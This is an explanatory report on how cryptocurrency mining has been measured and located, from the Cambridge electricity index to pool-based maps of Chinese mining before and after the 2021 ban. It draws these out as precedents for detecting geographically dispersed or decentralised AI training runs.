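# Cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for detecting dispersed compute

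## How mining and dispersed AI training work, and what each reveals

Cryptocurrency mining is the computing work that maintains the shared ledger of a currency such as Bitcoin and earns new coins for whoever does it. It uses a great deal of electricity and can run almost anywhere with power and an internet connection. Many miners have had good reason to hide, because their governments had banned mining or they were stealing the electricity. Between 2017 and 2026, researchers, utilities, police forces and governments tried to work out how much mining was happening and where the machines were, with very uneven success.

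Developers have usually trained large AI models in a single big data centre, which is hard to hide. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, write that developers can now spread one training run over several distant sites, or over machines lent by volunteers, and worry that such runs will be harder to detect and stop. Mining and this kind of training both use dispersed compute, meaning processors at many separate sites that work on one task or for one operator.

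### Proof of work

Bitcoin has no bank that decides which payments count and in what order. In place of a bank it has a contest called proof of work. About every ten minutes one computer somewhere wins, and its owner adds the next batch of payments, a block, to the ledger. The contest runs like this:

1. A miner collects waiting payments into a candidate block, then adds a reference to the previous block and a number that can be anything.
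2. The miner's machine puts an 80-byte summary of the block through a hash function, a fixed recipe that turns any input into a number that looks random.
3. If the result falls below a published threshold, the guess wins. If not, the machine changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
4. The winner sends the block to everyone else. They check it, which takes one quick calculation, and start on the next.
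5. The winner keeps the reward, which since April 2024 has been 3.125 new bitcoin per block plus the fees on the payments.

Nobody knows a faster method than guessing, so a miner's chance of winning equals its share of all guesses. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second made by one machine or by the whole network.

The difficulty is the published setting that fixes how many guesses a block takes on average. Every 2,016 blocks, Bitcoin's software compares the time they took with a target of two weeks and adjusts the difficulty. If miners double the number of machines, blocks arrive every five minutes instead of every ten, until the next adjustment doubles the difficulty and restores the ten-minute average. Since the difficulty is recorded in every copy of the ledger, anyone can combine it with the pace of blocks to estimate the whole network's hashrate, though estimating electricity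 use from the hashrate requires assumptions about which machines miners own. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses a figure of about 943 exahashes per second (EH/s), which is nearly 10^21 guesses per second, or roughly 6 × 10^23 per block.

At such odds, a recent machine that makes 200 trillion guesses a second would win a block on its own about once in 90 years. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' guesses and splits the reward. The pool gives each member a separate part of the search. Members send back their near misses, which are guesses that fail the real threshold but pass an easier one. The rate of near misses shows how much each member contributes, so the pool operator has a running estimate of every member's hashrate. The operator also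 sees the internet address each member connects from, although that address may belong to a relay.

Bitcoin miners use ASICs, chips that can do only the calculation they were built for. Some smaller currencies, such as Monero, use a puzzle that suits ordinary processors, which is why miners can profit from hijacked office computers.

### Why mining spreads out, and why officials went looking

Each guess is independent of the others, so a machine in Kazakhstan and a machine in Texas can mine without exchanging data. Miners exchange so little data with their pools that a poor household connection is enough. An owner can therefore split a farm of a thousand machines among a hundred sheds with some inconvenience but almost no loss of output. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap, such as near dams with spare power or in countries that subsidise household tariffs.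 Others steal electricity by bypassing the meter.

Officials wanted to find mining operations for several reasons. Mining machines run day and night, and a few dozen can overload a neighbourhood transformer. When miners steal power, the utility and its paying customers bear the cost. In a country with capital controls, mining turns local electricity into something the owner can sell abroad without going through a bank. Mining powered by coal or gas also adds emissions that governments have promised to cut.

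How people looked for cryptocurrency mining depended on why they were looking. A utility trying to recover its money looks for unbilled power, which doesn't require knowing the national total. A climate researcher wants that total and may not care about any single mining site.

### Training one model at many sites

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers commonly divide the work by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own portion of the text. The groups then average their adjustments before any of them starts the next repetition.

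In training, unlike in mining, every step depends on what all the other groups of chips did in the step before, and each group must send a message about as large as the model itself. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take over home internet lines that upload 60 megabits a second. For a model of 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges in a full run would take 5,000 years. Developers therefore usually put all the chips in one building and connect them with very fast cables.

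Low-communication training is a family of methods in which separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely, so that ordinary internet links can be enough. The best-known is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Call the shared parameters θ:

1. Every site starts from the same θ.
2. Site *r* trains alone for H steps on its own text and ends with slightly different parameters, θ_r.
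3. The site computes how far it has moved, Δ_r = θ − θ_r.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them. All of them then move to θ − α × (the average), where α sets the size of the move, and start again.

According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), synchronising sites only once every H steps reduces synchronisation by a factor of about H but somewhat lowers the quality of the combined update. Douillard's group went as high as H = 500 with only a small drop in quality. The drop grows with the number of sites. By Epoch AI's reading of later experiments, going from one site to eight is like training with 1.5 times less computing, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests a developer would need six times as much computing for the same result.

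Developers also shrink the messages. In the training run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only one value in 64, using two bits for the value and twelve for its position. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller. Because the model had 72 billion parameters, each participant still sent about two gigabytes per round, but the exchange took only 70 seconds, compared with 20 minutes of computing.

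A different approach splits the model itself across machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each machine holds only a few layers of the model and passes its intermediate results to a machine that holds the next few. A home graphics card can then help train a model far too big for its memory. But the machines must exchange data constantly, and the method works over the internet only because the developers compressed the intermediate results about a hundredfold.

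### One coordinator or many contributors

People use "distributed" and "decentralised" loosely for dispersed AI training, but Kryś and colleagues propose distinguishing them. By their definitions, distributed training uses several physically distant pools of compute under one central coordinator. Decentralised training uses compute that a community contributes, without a central coordinator.

Companies distribute their training mostly because it is hard to find enough power in one place. By 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, for example, were each trained across several data centres. Supporters of decentralised training mostly want models that no large company controls. To anyone searching for them, a company's sites resemble big industrial mining farms, while volunteers' machines are more like the miners in flats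 and garages.

In practice, systems in the second category only partly fit its definition. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol had become fully decentralised, and the main runs of 2026 still had a hub. Anyone with the hardware could join Covenant-72B, but a validator scored the submissions and chose which to use, and participants posted their updates to a commercial storage service. In Agora, a single component called the Authorizer admits every machine. These arrangements are more like a mining pool than Bitcoin as a whole, because a list of members exists somewhere.

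A coordinator also does not need its sites to be alike or always available. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central synchroniser that collects updates from independent groups of chips, each working at its own pace, and keeps the run going through continual hardware failures. Google DeepMind (2026), which developed the method, reported that mixtures of older and newer chips did as well as chips of a single type.

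Distributed AI computing had become very large by late 2026. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 20 November that clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips were outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join sites in different regions. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) described a similar commercial service for smaller customers, which joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one cluster over dedicated optical fibre.

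Decentralised runs were far smaller. The table gives three from 2026, including one that Cruz reported for the developer Macrocosmos in *Orion-100B*. Developers count training text in tokens, which are word fragments. The last column applies the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (Lidin and colleagues) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 Nvidia B200 chips | about 5 × 10^23 |
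| Pluralis-8B (Avraham and colleagues) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics cards | about 3 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B (Cruz) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single A100 chips in five US data centres, for about two days | about 7 × 10^20 |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computing these runs used. Orion-100B, a test of whether the system worked at all, has the higher count but took roughly 700 times less computing than Covenant-72B. The Covenant-72B run produced a usable model, about level with Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), a newsletter issue that covered the run, described the model as one that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned by 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a company blog post from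 April, described plans for a much larger run on the same network.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models. Covenant-72B falls within the range it gave. The computing used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, the gap would close in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough chips this decade. As one comparison, it values the Bitcoin network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI site. The comparison is only financial, because Bitcoin's ASICs cannot train AI models.

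### How much, where, and what

"Detecting" dispersed compute can mean three different things, and a method that is good at one may be useless for the others.

Bitcoin's mining difficulty gives a good estimate of the total computing power used for mining, without anyone having to locate the machines.

Electricity meter readings or a mining pool's log of internet addresses can point to the building or region where mining takes place, even without an estimate of the total amount of mining.

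Power use alone doesn't show what a machine is doing. A warehouse that draws 50 kilowatts around the clock might hold miners, frozen fish or cannabis plants. To find out, somebody has to go in, or examine the machine's software or its traffic. An inspector who sees a Bitcoin ASIC knows it is for mining, but seeing a graphics processor isn't enough, because the same chip can train a model, answer a chatbot's users or render a film.

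To answer any of these, an investigator needs some trace that the activity leaves behind. Six kinds come up again and again:

- Public output. A miner who keeps a block secret earns nothing, so mining always leaves a public record. Training leaves one only if the developers choose a design that does. The Covenant-72B run used a blockchain to coordinate its participants, and from it Lidin and colleagues could count at least 70 of them. A company that trains a model privately need publish nothing.
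- Electricity. Both activities draw a lot of it for long periods. Training chips may also fall idle together while the sites exchange updates.
- Heat. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, which fans or cooling plant must remove. Fans are noisy, and a thermal camera can pick up warm air at a vent.
- Network traffic. Miners exchange tiny messages with pools, often at known addresses and in a recognisable format. Training sites exchange gigabytes. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and internet addresses might expose a run that someone has split among cloud providers, if the providers shared what they saw, but they add that operators could probably disguise the pattern.
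- Hardware purchases. A few manufacturers make nearly all Bitcoin ASICs, and nobody buys one for another purpose. Eight B200s are also a conspicuous purchase, at least for a private person. The consumer graphics cards that trained Pluralis-8B are not, since people buy the same cards to play games.
- People. Neighbours complain about the noise, landlords visit, electricians talk and employees fall out with their bosses. A decentralised run that is open to anyone also has to advertise for contributors, and an investigator can read the advertisement as easily as a volunteer can.

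## How Cambridge researchers infer Bitcoin's electricity use

No meter covers the whole Bitcoin network, so every figure for its electricity use is an estimate. The best known is the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research institute at the University of Cambridge's business school, has published it since July 2019. The centre's researchers start from the hashrate and use the economics of mining to guess which machines miners own.

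The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains the calculation, which builds on work by Marc Bevand from 2017. It comes down to one multiplication:

power = hashrate × energy per guess × overhead for cooling and the like

The hashrate is known to within a few per cent, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the energy per guess.

### Hashrate from the difficulty

At a difficulty of 1, a guess wins about once in 2^32 tries, or roughly 4.3 billion. At difficulty D a block takes D × 2^32 guesses on average. Blocks should arrive every 600 seconds, so the hashrate is

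H = D × 2^32 / 600

According to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026), mining difficulty fell to 134.82 trillion on 14 November 2026. The formula converts that to a hashrate of about 965 EH/s. This is the average over the 2,016 blocks before the change, which took about 15.4 days instead of the intended 14.

Counting the blocks that miners have found since then gives a more up-to-date figure. If they found 150 blocks in a day when 144 were due, the hashrate was probably about 4% higher than the formula gives. But the extra blocks may just be luck. Blocks arrive at random, so a count of n blocks has a typical error of 1/√n, which is about 8% for one day (144 blocks) and 2% for a full adjustment period (2,016 blocks). Cambridge averages over seven days, which gives an error of about 3%. The researchers used to update their power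 estimate every 30 seconds, but they moved to 24-hour intervals in May 2021 because the real-time hashrate was unreliable, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log*.

A hidden mining machine adds as much to the rate of block production as the same machine at a listed company, so a total inferred from that rate includes both.

### Which machines are worth running

Cambridge assumes that miners want to make money, and that they switch off any machine that costs more in electricity than it earns.

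Suppose a machine needs η joules for a terahash, which is a trillion guesses. If electricity costs p dollars per joule, the machine spends η × p on each terahash. What it earns is the same for everybody: all miners' revenue for the day, R, divided by all the terahashes they computed that day, G. So the machine pays its way as long as

η ≤ R / (G × p)

The right-hand side is the profitability threshold. With round numbers it works out like this:

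1. The network runs at 1,000 EH/s, which is a billion terahashes per second, or 8.64 × 10^13 per day.
2. Miners earn $45 million a day between them. At 450 new bitcoin a day, and ignoring fees, that means a price of $100,000 per coin.
3. Each terahash therefore earns about 0.00005 cents.
4. Cambridge assumes that miners pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on average. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so 0.00005 cents buys about 37.5 joules.

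The break-even threshold is therefore 37.5 joules per terahash (J/TH). A machine that uses 34 J/TH makes a small profit, while one that uses 40 J/TH loses money.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 10 cents, it would halve to about 19 J/TH, and many machines would no longer count as profitable. Cambridge chose the 5-cent figure after talking to miners around the world, keeps it constant over time, and lets visitors to its website try other prices. The researchers also smooth the threshold over 14 days, because miners don't switch machines off whenever profitability briefly drops. If no machine is profitable, they use the most recent set of machines that was.

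### Three guesses at the hardware

The researchers keep a list of more than 100 Bitcoin ASICs with the speed and power use of each. They adjust the manufacturers' specifications with help from experts, because manufacturers tend to quote performance under ideal conditions. The threshold determines which of these machines are profitable on a given day.

That still leaves the question of how many of each profitable model are running. Cambridge gives three answers:

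- For the lower bound, every miner uses the most efficient model that exists.
- For the upper bound, every miner uses the least efficient model that still pays.
- For the best guess, miners use a mix of all the profitable models, with more weight on newer ones. A model has a weight of 1 in its first year, 0.8 in its second, and so on down to 0 after five years. The clock starts two months after release, to allow for shipping and installation.

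Each of the three estimates includes a different allowance for cooling and other overhead, expressed as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Mining facilities have a lower PUE than most data centres, because electricity is most of a miner's running cost and many machines need little more than fans. Cambridge uses a PUE of 1.01 for the lower bound, 1.10 for the best guess and 1.20 for the upper bound.

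Suppose only three models in this example fall below the 37.5 J/TH threshold. One is new and uses 16 J/TH, one is in its third year and uses 22, and one is in its fifth year and uses 34. Their weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, so the weighted average is 20 J/TH.

| Estimate | Efficiency | PUE | Power | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 16 J/TH | 1.01 | 16 GW | 142 TWh |
| Best guess | 20 J/TH | 1.10 | 22 GW | 193 TWh |
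| Upper bound | 34 J/TH | 1.20 | 41 GW | 357 TWh |

The upper bound has an odd property. If some model sits right at the threshold, the hashrate cancels out of the formula. What remains is the miners' revenue divided by the price of electricity, times 1.20. In the example that is 45 GW, whatever the hashrate. In effect the upper bound is a statement about money: miners can't go on spending more on electricity than they earn. (It is slightly too generous even so, because the threshold leaves out the cost of cooling. Miners at the upper bound would be spending 120% of their revenue on power.)

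### How wide the range is

In January 2024, Cambridge's best guess for Bitcoin's power demand was 19.0 GW, with a lower bound of 9.1 GW and an upper bound of 44.0 GW. SQ Magazine gives the same bounds in annual terms, as 80 and 390 TWh. The upper bound is almost five times the lower. The two PUE figures account for a factor of only 1.2, and uncertainty about the machines accounts for the remaining factor of four.

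The range widens when mining is very profitable, because a high threshold adds more old machines to the basket. The Electricity Forum's *How Bitcoin's vast energy use could burst its bubble* cites an earlier range of 40 to 445 TWh, with a central estimate of about 130 TWh.

Neither bound is meant to be realistic. Factories can't make enough of the newest machine to supply the whole world, and a company with limited space won't fill it with the least efficient machine that still breaks even. People therefore quote the best guess, which depends on the weights.

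The best guess can also change quickly. It peaked at 180 TWh a year in March 2024. In April the reward per block halved, and by the end of June the estimate was 137 TWh. Some miners probably switched off old machines, but the calculation removes a machine model from the basket within weeks of its becoming unprofitable, even if miners are still running it.

By the end of December 2024, the best guess was back up to 183 TWh, with a hashrate of 796 EH/s and an average of 23.7 J/TH. For November 2026, the 965 EH/s calculated above would mean about 186 TWh if the average machine needed 20 J/TH. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance last recorded additions to its hardware list in February 2025. If the list has not changed since then, the basket lacks the newest machines and the best guess is probably somewhat high.

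### The 2023 revision

The Cambridge researchers have changed the weights they give to different models of mining machine more than once. At first they gave every profitable model an equal share of the hashrate. In July 2021 they added an estimate from the data company Coin Metrics of how many Antminer S7s and S9s, two old models made by Bitmain, were still running.

Coin Metrics had found a way to estimate which machine models miners use from the nonce, the arbitrary number in a winning block. Some models search through the possible numbers in a characteristic pattern, which leaves faint traces in the nonces recorded in the public ledger. Over time, though, the method seemed to overstate how many old machines were still in use. Cambridge dropped it in May 2022 and went back to assuming equal shares for each model, this time leaving out machines more than five years old and those from minor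 manufacturers.

Until August 2023, Cambridge gave different models of mining machine equal shares of the hashrate. Alexander Neumueller, who leads the centre's research on the climate impact of digital assets, described a problem with this method in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (2023). Newer machines are far more powerful than old ones. An Antminer S9 from 2016 makes 11.5 trillion guesses a second, while an S19 XP from 2022 makes 140 trillion. Giving both models an equal share therefore means assuming that miners run about twelve S9s for every S19 XP.

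This mattered little while mining was barely profitable, since the threshold kept old machines out. When the price of bitcoin soared, they returned to the basket. For December 2017, the old method implied that most of the world's machines were models from 2013 and 2014. Neumueller gave another example in Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?*. He thought the Antminer S5, a 2014 model, had become profitable again in 2021. It makes just over one trillion guesses a second, compared with 100 trillion for new machines in 2021.

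There was also good reason to think that miners had discarded their old machines in 2021. China's ban on mining that year displaced so many machines that some brand-new ones sat in warehouses for lack of space. Anyone with space would have used it for the best equipment.

Neumueller checked this against two sets of trade data:

- US import records list mining equipment by weight. Neumueller converted kilograms to hashrate using the specifications of recent machines and found that imports between March 2022 and March 2023 could have added about 56 EH/s in the United States. Scaled up by the US share of mining, that made 147 EH/s worldwide. The network actually grew by 131 EH/s, so new machines could explain all the growth.
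- The manufacturer Canaan publishes its sales. Of all the hashrate it sold from 2017 to 2021, 45% came from a model less than a year old. The old method gave machines of that age 12% of the network's hashrate, and the new weights give them 21%. For machines less than three years old, the new weights and Canaan's sales both come to about three quarters, compared with 59% under the old method.

Neither check is very strong. Canaan made less than a fifth of the ASICs sold worldwide, and a machine sold in December may not be running until February. The sales figures suggest that even the new weights are too high for old machines, but Neumueller was cautious with data from a single company.

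The revision cut the estimate for 2021 from 104 to 89 TWh and the one for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. Estimates for earlier years hardly changed. The network and its measured hashrate were the same as before. The 15 TWh cut for 2021, enough to supply more than a million American homes for a year, came from a different assumption about how long miners keep their machines. Blockworks reported that JPMorgan lowered its estimate of the cost of producing one bitcoin from $21,000 to $18,000 after the revision.

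### Rival estimates

Other researchers have made the same calculation with different ways of guessing the hardware, or without guessing it at all.

Digiconomist, a website run by the researcher Alex de Vries, estimates electricity use from miners' income. It assumes that miners spend a certain share of their revenue on electricity and divides that amount by the price of electricity. In the example above, 60% of $45 million a day would buy about 197 TWh a year, very close to the best guess. But the estimate moves with the price of bitcoin, even though miners don't replace their machines every time the price changes. In mid-November 2026 a bitcoin cost $67,128, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining cost and miner capitulation explained*, so 450 new coins a day were worth about $30 million. The same 60% would then buy only 132 TWh a year, about 30% less than the estimate based on hashrate.

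In 2019, Stoll, Klaaßen and Gallersdörfer estimated that Bitcoin used 45.8 TWh of electricity a year, based on figures that hardware manufacturers had disclosed when applying to list their shares. Cambridge's researchers found their own early results very close to this, even though they had given every hardware model equal weight.

Coin Metrics used its nonce fingerprints to estimate that the Bitcoin network was using electricity at a rate of 117.4 TWh a year in June 2023. Cambridge's estimates for the first seven and a half months of 2023 work out to about 113 TWh a year with its revised method and about 122 TWh with its old one.

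De Vries and three colleagues published an estimate of 117.3 TWh in February 2022. A month earlier, the investment company CoinShares had published one of 89.0 TWh.

By the early 2020s, careful estimates for similar dates differed by about a third at most. The gap was much larger in 2018, when two studies published three months apart gave 105 and 30 TWh.

Jonathan Koomey, who has long studied the electricity use of computers, reviewed the early estimates in 2019. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which refers its readers to this review, says that some papers averaged over unsuitable periods and others simply extrapolated. Extrapolation fails because mining machines become more efficient. From January 2021 to December 2024, the hashrate rose by 455%, but Cambridge's estimate of electricity use rose by only 111%. Assuming that electricity use would grow in proportion to the hashrate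 over that period would have given a figure 2.6 times Cambridge's estimate.

Lei, Masanet and Koomey compared 22 studies in 2021, proposed a set of best practices, and found that the Cambridge index, as it then stood, came closest to following them. Researchers prefer to build estimates from the bottom up, with data from real mining sites, and treat a calculation like Cambridge's as a reasonable substitute where such data don't exist. The weakness of Cambridge's method is that its basket of machines is hypothetical, and choosing the weights carefully doesn't replace asking miners what they own.

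### Asking the miners

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed mining companies in the summer of 2024. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) gives the answers of 49 companies, which together had 268 EH/s, or 48% of the Bitcoin network's total hashrate.

Weighted by size, their machines needed 28.2 J/TH. The index had assumed 25.3 for the same date. For earlier years, the researchers had surveys by an industry group, the Bitcoin Mining Council, to compare with:

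| Date | Miners' reports | Cambridge index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 40.6 J/TH | 41.8 J/TH | +3% |
| June 2023 | 36.9 J/TH | 34.5 J/TH | −7% |
| June 2024 | 28.2 J/TH | 25.3 J/TH | −10% |

This is good agreement for a calculation that involves no contact with any mine, although the index's assumptions about miners' equipment seem to have become more optimistic over time.

The totals agree even more closely, though partly by luck. From the survey, the researchers calculated that Bitcoin used 138.2 TWh a year, while the index gave 137.4. They took this as a sign that the electricity use of a decentralised network can be estimated with a reasonable margin of error. But the survey figure is just the hashrate multiplied by 28.2 J/TH, with nothing added for cooling, whereas the index includes a PUE of 1.10. With the same PUE, the survey total would be about 152 TWh, and the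 gap would be 10% instead of less than 1%. The companies also reported 7.3 GW of power capacity, which comes to about 133 TWh when scaled up to the whole network, but it isn't clear how much cooling they counted. Both totals also use the same hashrate, so the survey only tests the index's assumption about machines.

The survey does support Cambridge's assumed electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The median company paid 4.5 cents for electricity alone and 5.55 cents with everything included.

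A more serious worry is that the survey's respondents may not represent the industry. American sites made up 75% of the activity in the survey, while another estimate put the US share at 36%. No data came from China, and Russia was probably underrepresented. Miners who are breaking the law are unlikely to respond. Half the companies that registered never finished the survey, mostly because it was so long and detailed. The larger respondents had more efficient machines than the smaller ones, so if the missing miners are mostly small, the true average efficiency may be worse than 28.2 J/TH.

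Efficiency also varied widely between companies, from 18 to 71.4 J/TH, with a median of 29.5. By November 2026 many of those machines would have been unprofitable, since revenue of about $30 million a day and a hashrate of 965 EH/s put the profitability threshold at around 26 J/TH. This is consistent with Khaleej Times' *How much power does bitcoin really use?*, which says thin margins in 2026 were forcing out the less efficient miners.

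The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports preliminary results from a second survey, which Neumueller presented at a conference in Dallas. The companies surveyed represent a little more than half of the hashrate. Neumueller put Bitcoin's electricity use at about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, 38% more than in June 2024. If the researchers left out cooling again, the real figure would be closer to 210 TWh. About 10% of the companies said they had already given some of their power to AI or similar computing. In the first survey, such work took up less than half a per cent of the companies' capacity.

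### Ethereum and graphics cards

Until September 2022, Ethereum was the second-largest user of electricity among cryptocurrencies, and people mined it mostly with graphics cards. Of all the networks Cambridge has studied, it used mining hardware most similar to the hardware used for AI. Ethereum then switched to a system in which participants put up a deposit instead of making guesses, a change known as the Merge.

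The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated Ethereum's electricity use in much the same way as Bitcoin's. Ethereum also had a public hashrate and public rewards, so the first two steps carried over. The hardware was harder, and the researchers had to make several new assumptions:

- Graphics card manufacturers mostly don't say how fast their cards mine, because that isn't what the cards are for. The researchers took speeds from independent benchmark sites.
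- Mining Ethereum required a large file that had to fit in the card's memory, and the file kept growing. The researchers removed each card from the list once the file was too big for it, even if it would still have been profitable.
- Many cards come in several versions with different amounts of memory. The researchers counted only one version of each, to avoid giving popular designs too much weight.
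- A graphics card can't mine by itself. It needs a computer around it, and the power supply loses some electricity as heat. The researchers multiplied each card's power use by 1.03 and divided it by 0.90, which adds about 14%.
- They assumed a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the figure for Bitcoin.

The researchers had no data on overhead for Ethereum, so they used the PUE figures from Bitcoin. They also assigned every profitable hardware model an equal share, an approach they later abandoned in their Bitcoin estimates. Their results were close to some rival estimates but differed considerably from others.

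The task's memory requirement is useful because it rules out part of the hardware regardless of how miners behave. It can't distinguish mining cards from gaming cards, but the Cambridge researchers didn't need that distinction. The public hashrate already gave them the amount of mining, so they needed the list of cards only to estimate average efficiency.

That was no longer possible after the Merge. Mathew (2026) reports in *Ethereum News* that Cambridge found Ethereum's energy use fell by 99.98%. But the cards still existed, and their owners could sell them to gamers, use them to mine smaller currencies or rent them out for other computing, none of which would appear in Ethereum's ledger.

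### What the method needs

The most important of the method's three requirements is a public measure of output. Researchers can tell from Bitcoin's difficulty how much work miners are doing, even if every miner refuses to talk to them. The rest of the calculation converts that figure into electricity use.

Researchers also need to know what hardware miners use. Three manufacturers made over 99% of the machines in the 2024 survey, and Bitmain alone made 82%, so a list of about a hundred models covers almost every machine that is profitable to run. In 2014, when mining hardware was changing fast, O'Dwyer and Malone could only narrow Bitcoin's electricity use to between 0.9 and 87.6 TWh a year.

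Finally, the method requires operators to seek profit and pay a roughly normal price for power. These conditions let Cambridge rule out old machines without seeing them. In the worked example, a miner who paid 1 cent per kilowatt-hour could still make money at 188 J/TH, and one who stole electricity could profitably run any working machine. A few such miners don't invalidate the estimate. If 5% of the hashrate came from machines that needed 60 J/TH instead of 20, the network would use 10% more electricity than the best guess, which is well within the estimated range.

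Nobody could find those miners from the index, though, because it has no information about location. Cambridge mapped miners by country separately, using data from mining pools.

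## China's 2021 ban and the miners who stayed

China had more Bitcoin mining than any other country until its government banned the activity in 2021. The Cambridge researchers' map of mining locations, which is separate from their electricity index, showed no mining in China in July and August of that year. In September it showed China back in second place, with more than a fifth of the world's hashrate. The researchers concluded that many Chinese miners had probably never stopped.

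### How Cambridge maps miners

The map relies on the internet addresses in mining pools' records, which usually indicate a country and often a province. When Cambridge launched its map in May 2020, three pools had agreed to help, and CoinDesk reported that the tool had taken a year to develop. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes a procedure that keeps the addresses themselves private:

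1. Each partner pool looks up its members' addresses and works out how much hashrate comes from each country. Some pools do the same for provinces.
2. The pool sends Cambridge these totals, without the addresses.
3. The researchers check the totals against public data and merge them into one sample.
4. They assume that the rest of the network has the same geography. If 40% of the hashrate in the sample comes from one country, they give that country 40% of the world total.

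The sample covered 32% to 38% of the network, depending on the period, and was skewed towards China, where most of the partner pools had once been headquartered. Apolline Blandin, who led Cambridge's work on cryptocurrency, told CoinDesk that the sample might undercount North America and Europe.

Such a bias can be large. Suppose half of all mining is in China, and the partner pools handle 45% of Chinese mining but only 25% of mining elsewhere. The pools would cover 35% of the network, about the same share as Cambridge's data, but 64% of the hashrate in their records would be Chinese.

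The researchers had some reasons to trust the sample anyway. The Chinese pools charged low fees and ran servers around the world, so many foreign miners used them. The pools were also separate businesses, so the researchers could compare their figures. Neither point rules out a bias like the one in the example. Foundry, an American pool, also joined the sample starting with the February 2021 data, which would have tended to raise the US share even if no machine had moved.

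The other weak point is the address itself, because it may belong to a relay. One pool's records placed so much mining in Zhejiang, a province on the east coast, that the researchers redistributed it among the other Chinese provinces. They also put an asterisk next to Germany and Ireland, which had 3.06% and 1.97% of the world's hashrate on the map in 2022, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. They expected such errors to stay moderate in normal times, because a slow, roundabout connection loses a miner some revenue.

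### Other ways to use addresses

Some earlier studies were much cruder. *Promoting Rigour in Blockchains Energy & Environmental Footprint Research* (2022), a review of the field, criticises studies that placed all of a pool's miners wherever the pool had its server, even though anyone can join a pool from anywhere. Another study in the review treated the members of BTC.com as typical of all Chinese pools, and those of one European pool as typical of all European pools.

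Maps of Bitcoin's nodes, the computers that store and pass on the ledger, are no better for this purpose because most nodes aren't miners, as *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) points out. For that study, the researchers compiled a database of known mining operations, which leaves out any that have stayed hidden. Cambridge had considered keeping such a list but decided against it because it would need constant checking and could expose individual operators.

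Investigators can also look for the machines directly. Stoll, Klaaßen and Gallersdörfer, whose 2019 electricity estimate was discussed earlier, did this with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Misra (2024), in *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets*, shows tax officials how such a search works. Network connections go through numbered ports, and some popular mining pools use port 3333. Misra searched Shodan for devices with that port open and looked at one in South Korea and one in Poland. Both had few other ports open, while an ordinary computer often has more, so Misra judged that they were probably mining.

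Misra thinks such searches can show trends in a country or city but can't give an accurate count. Even the trends seem doubtful, because a scan finds only devices that accept outside connections, and most miners sit behind a router that blocks those connections. Some of the results may also be pool servers or unrelated software, since a machine that connects to port 3333 at a pool doesn't need to open the same port itself. Misra also mentions 2022 work by Sun and colleagues that combined tracking of individual miners with spatial statistics.

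### From 75% to zero

The Cambridge map begins in September 2019, when China had 75.5% of the world's hashrate and the United States had 4.1%. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that by April 2021 China's share had fallen to 46% and the United States' had risen to 16.8%. Kazakhstan was third with 8.2%. China's share was therefore falling well before the ban, but China may not have had fewer machines, because the network was growing.

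In those years the map seems to have worked well. People in the industry had long said that Chinese miners moved with the seasons, and Rauchs could now see it in the data. During 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, when the province had plenty of cheap hydropower. Over the same months, Xinjiang's share fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. Miners there relied mainly on coal.

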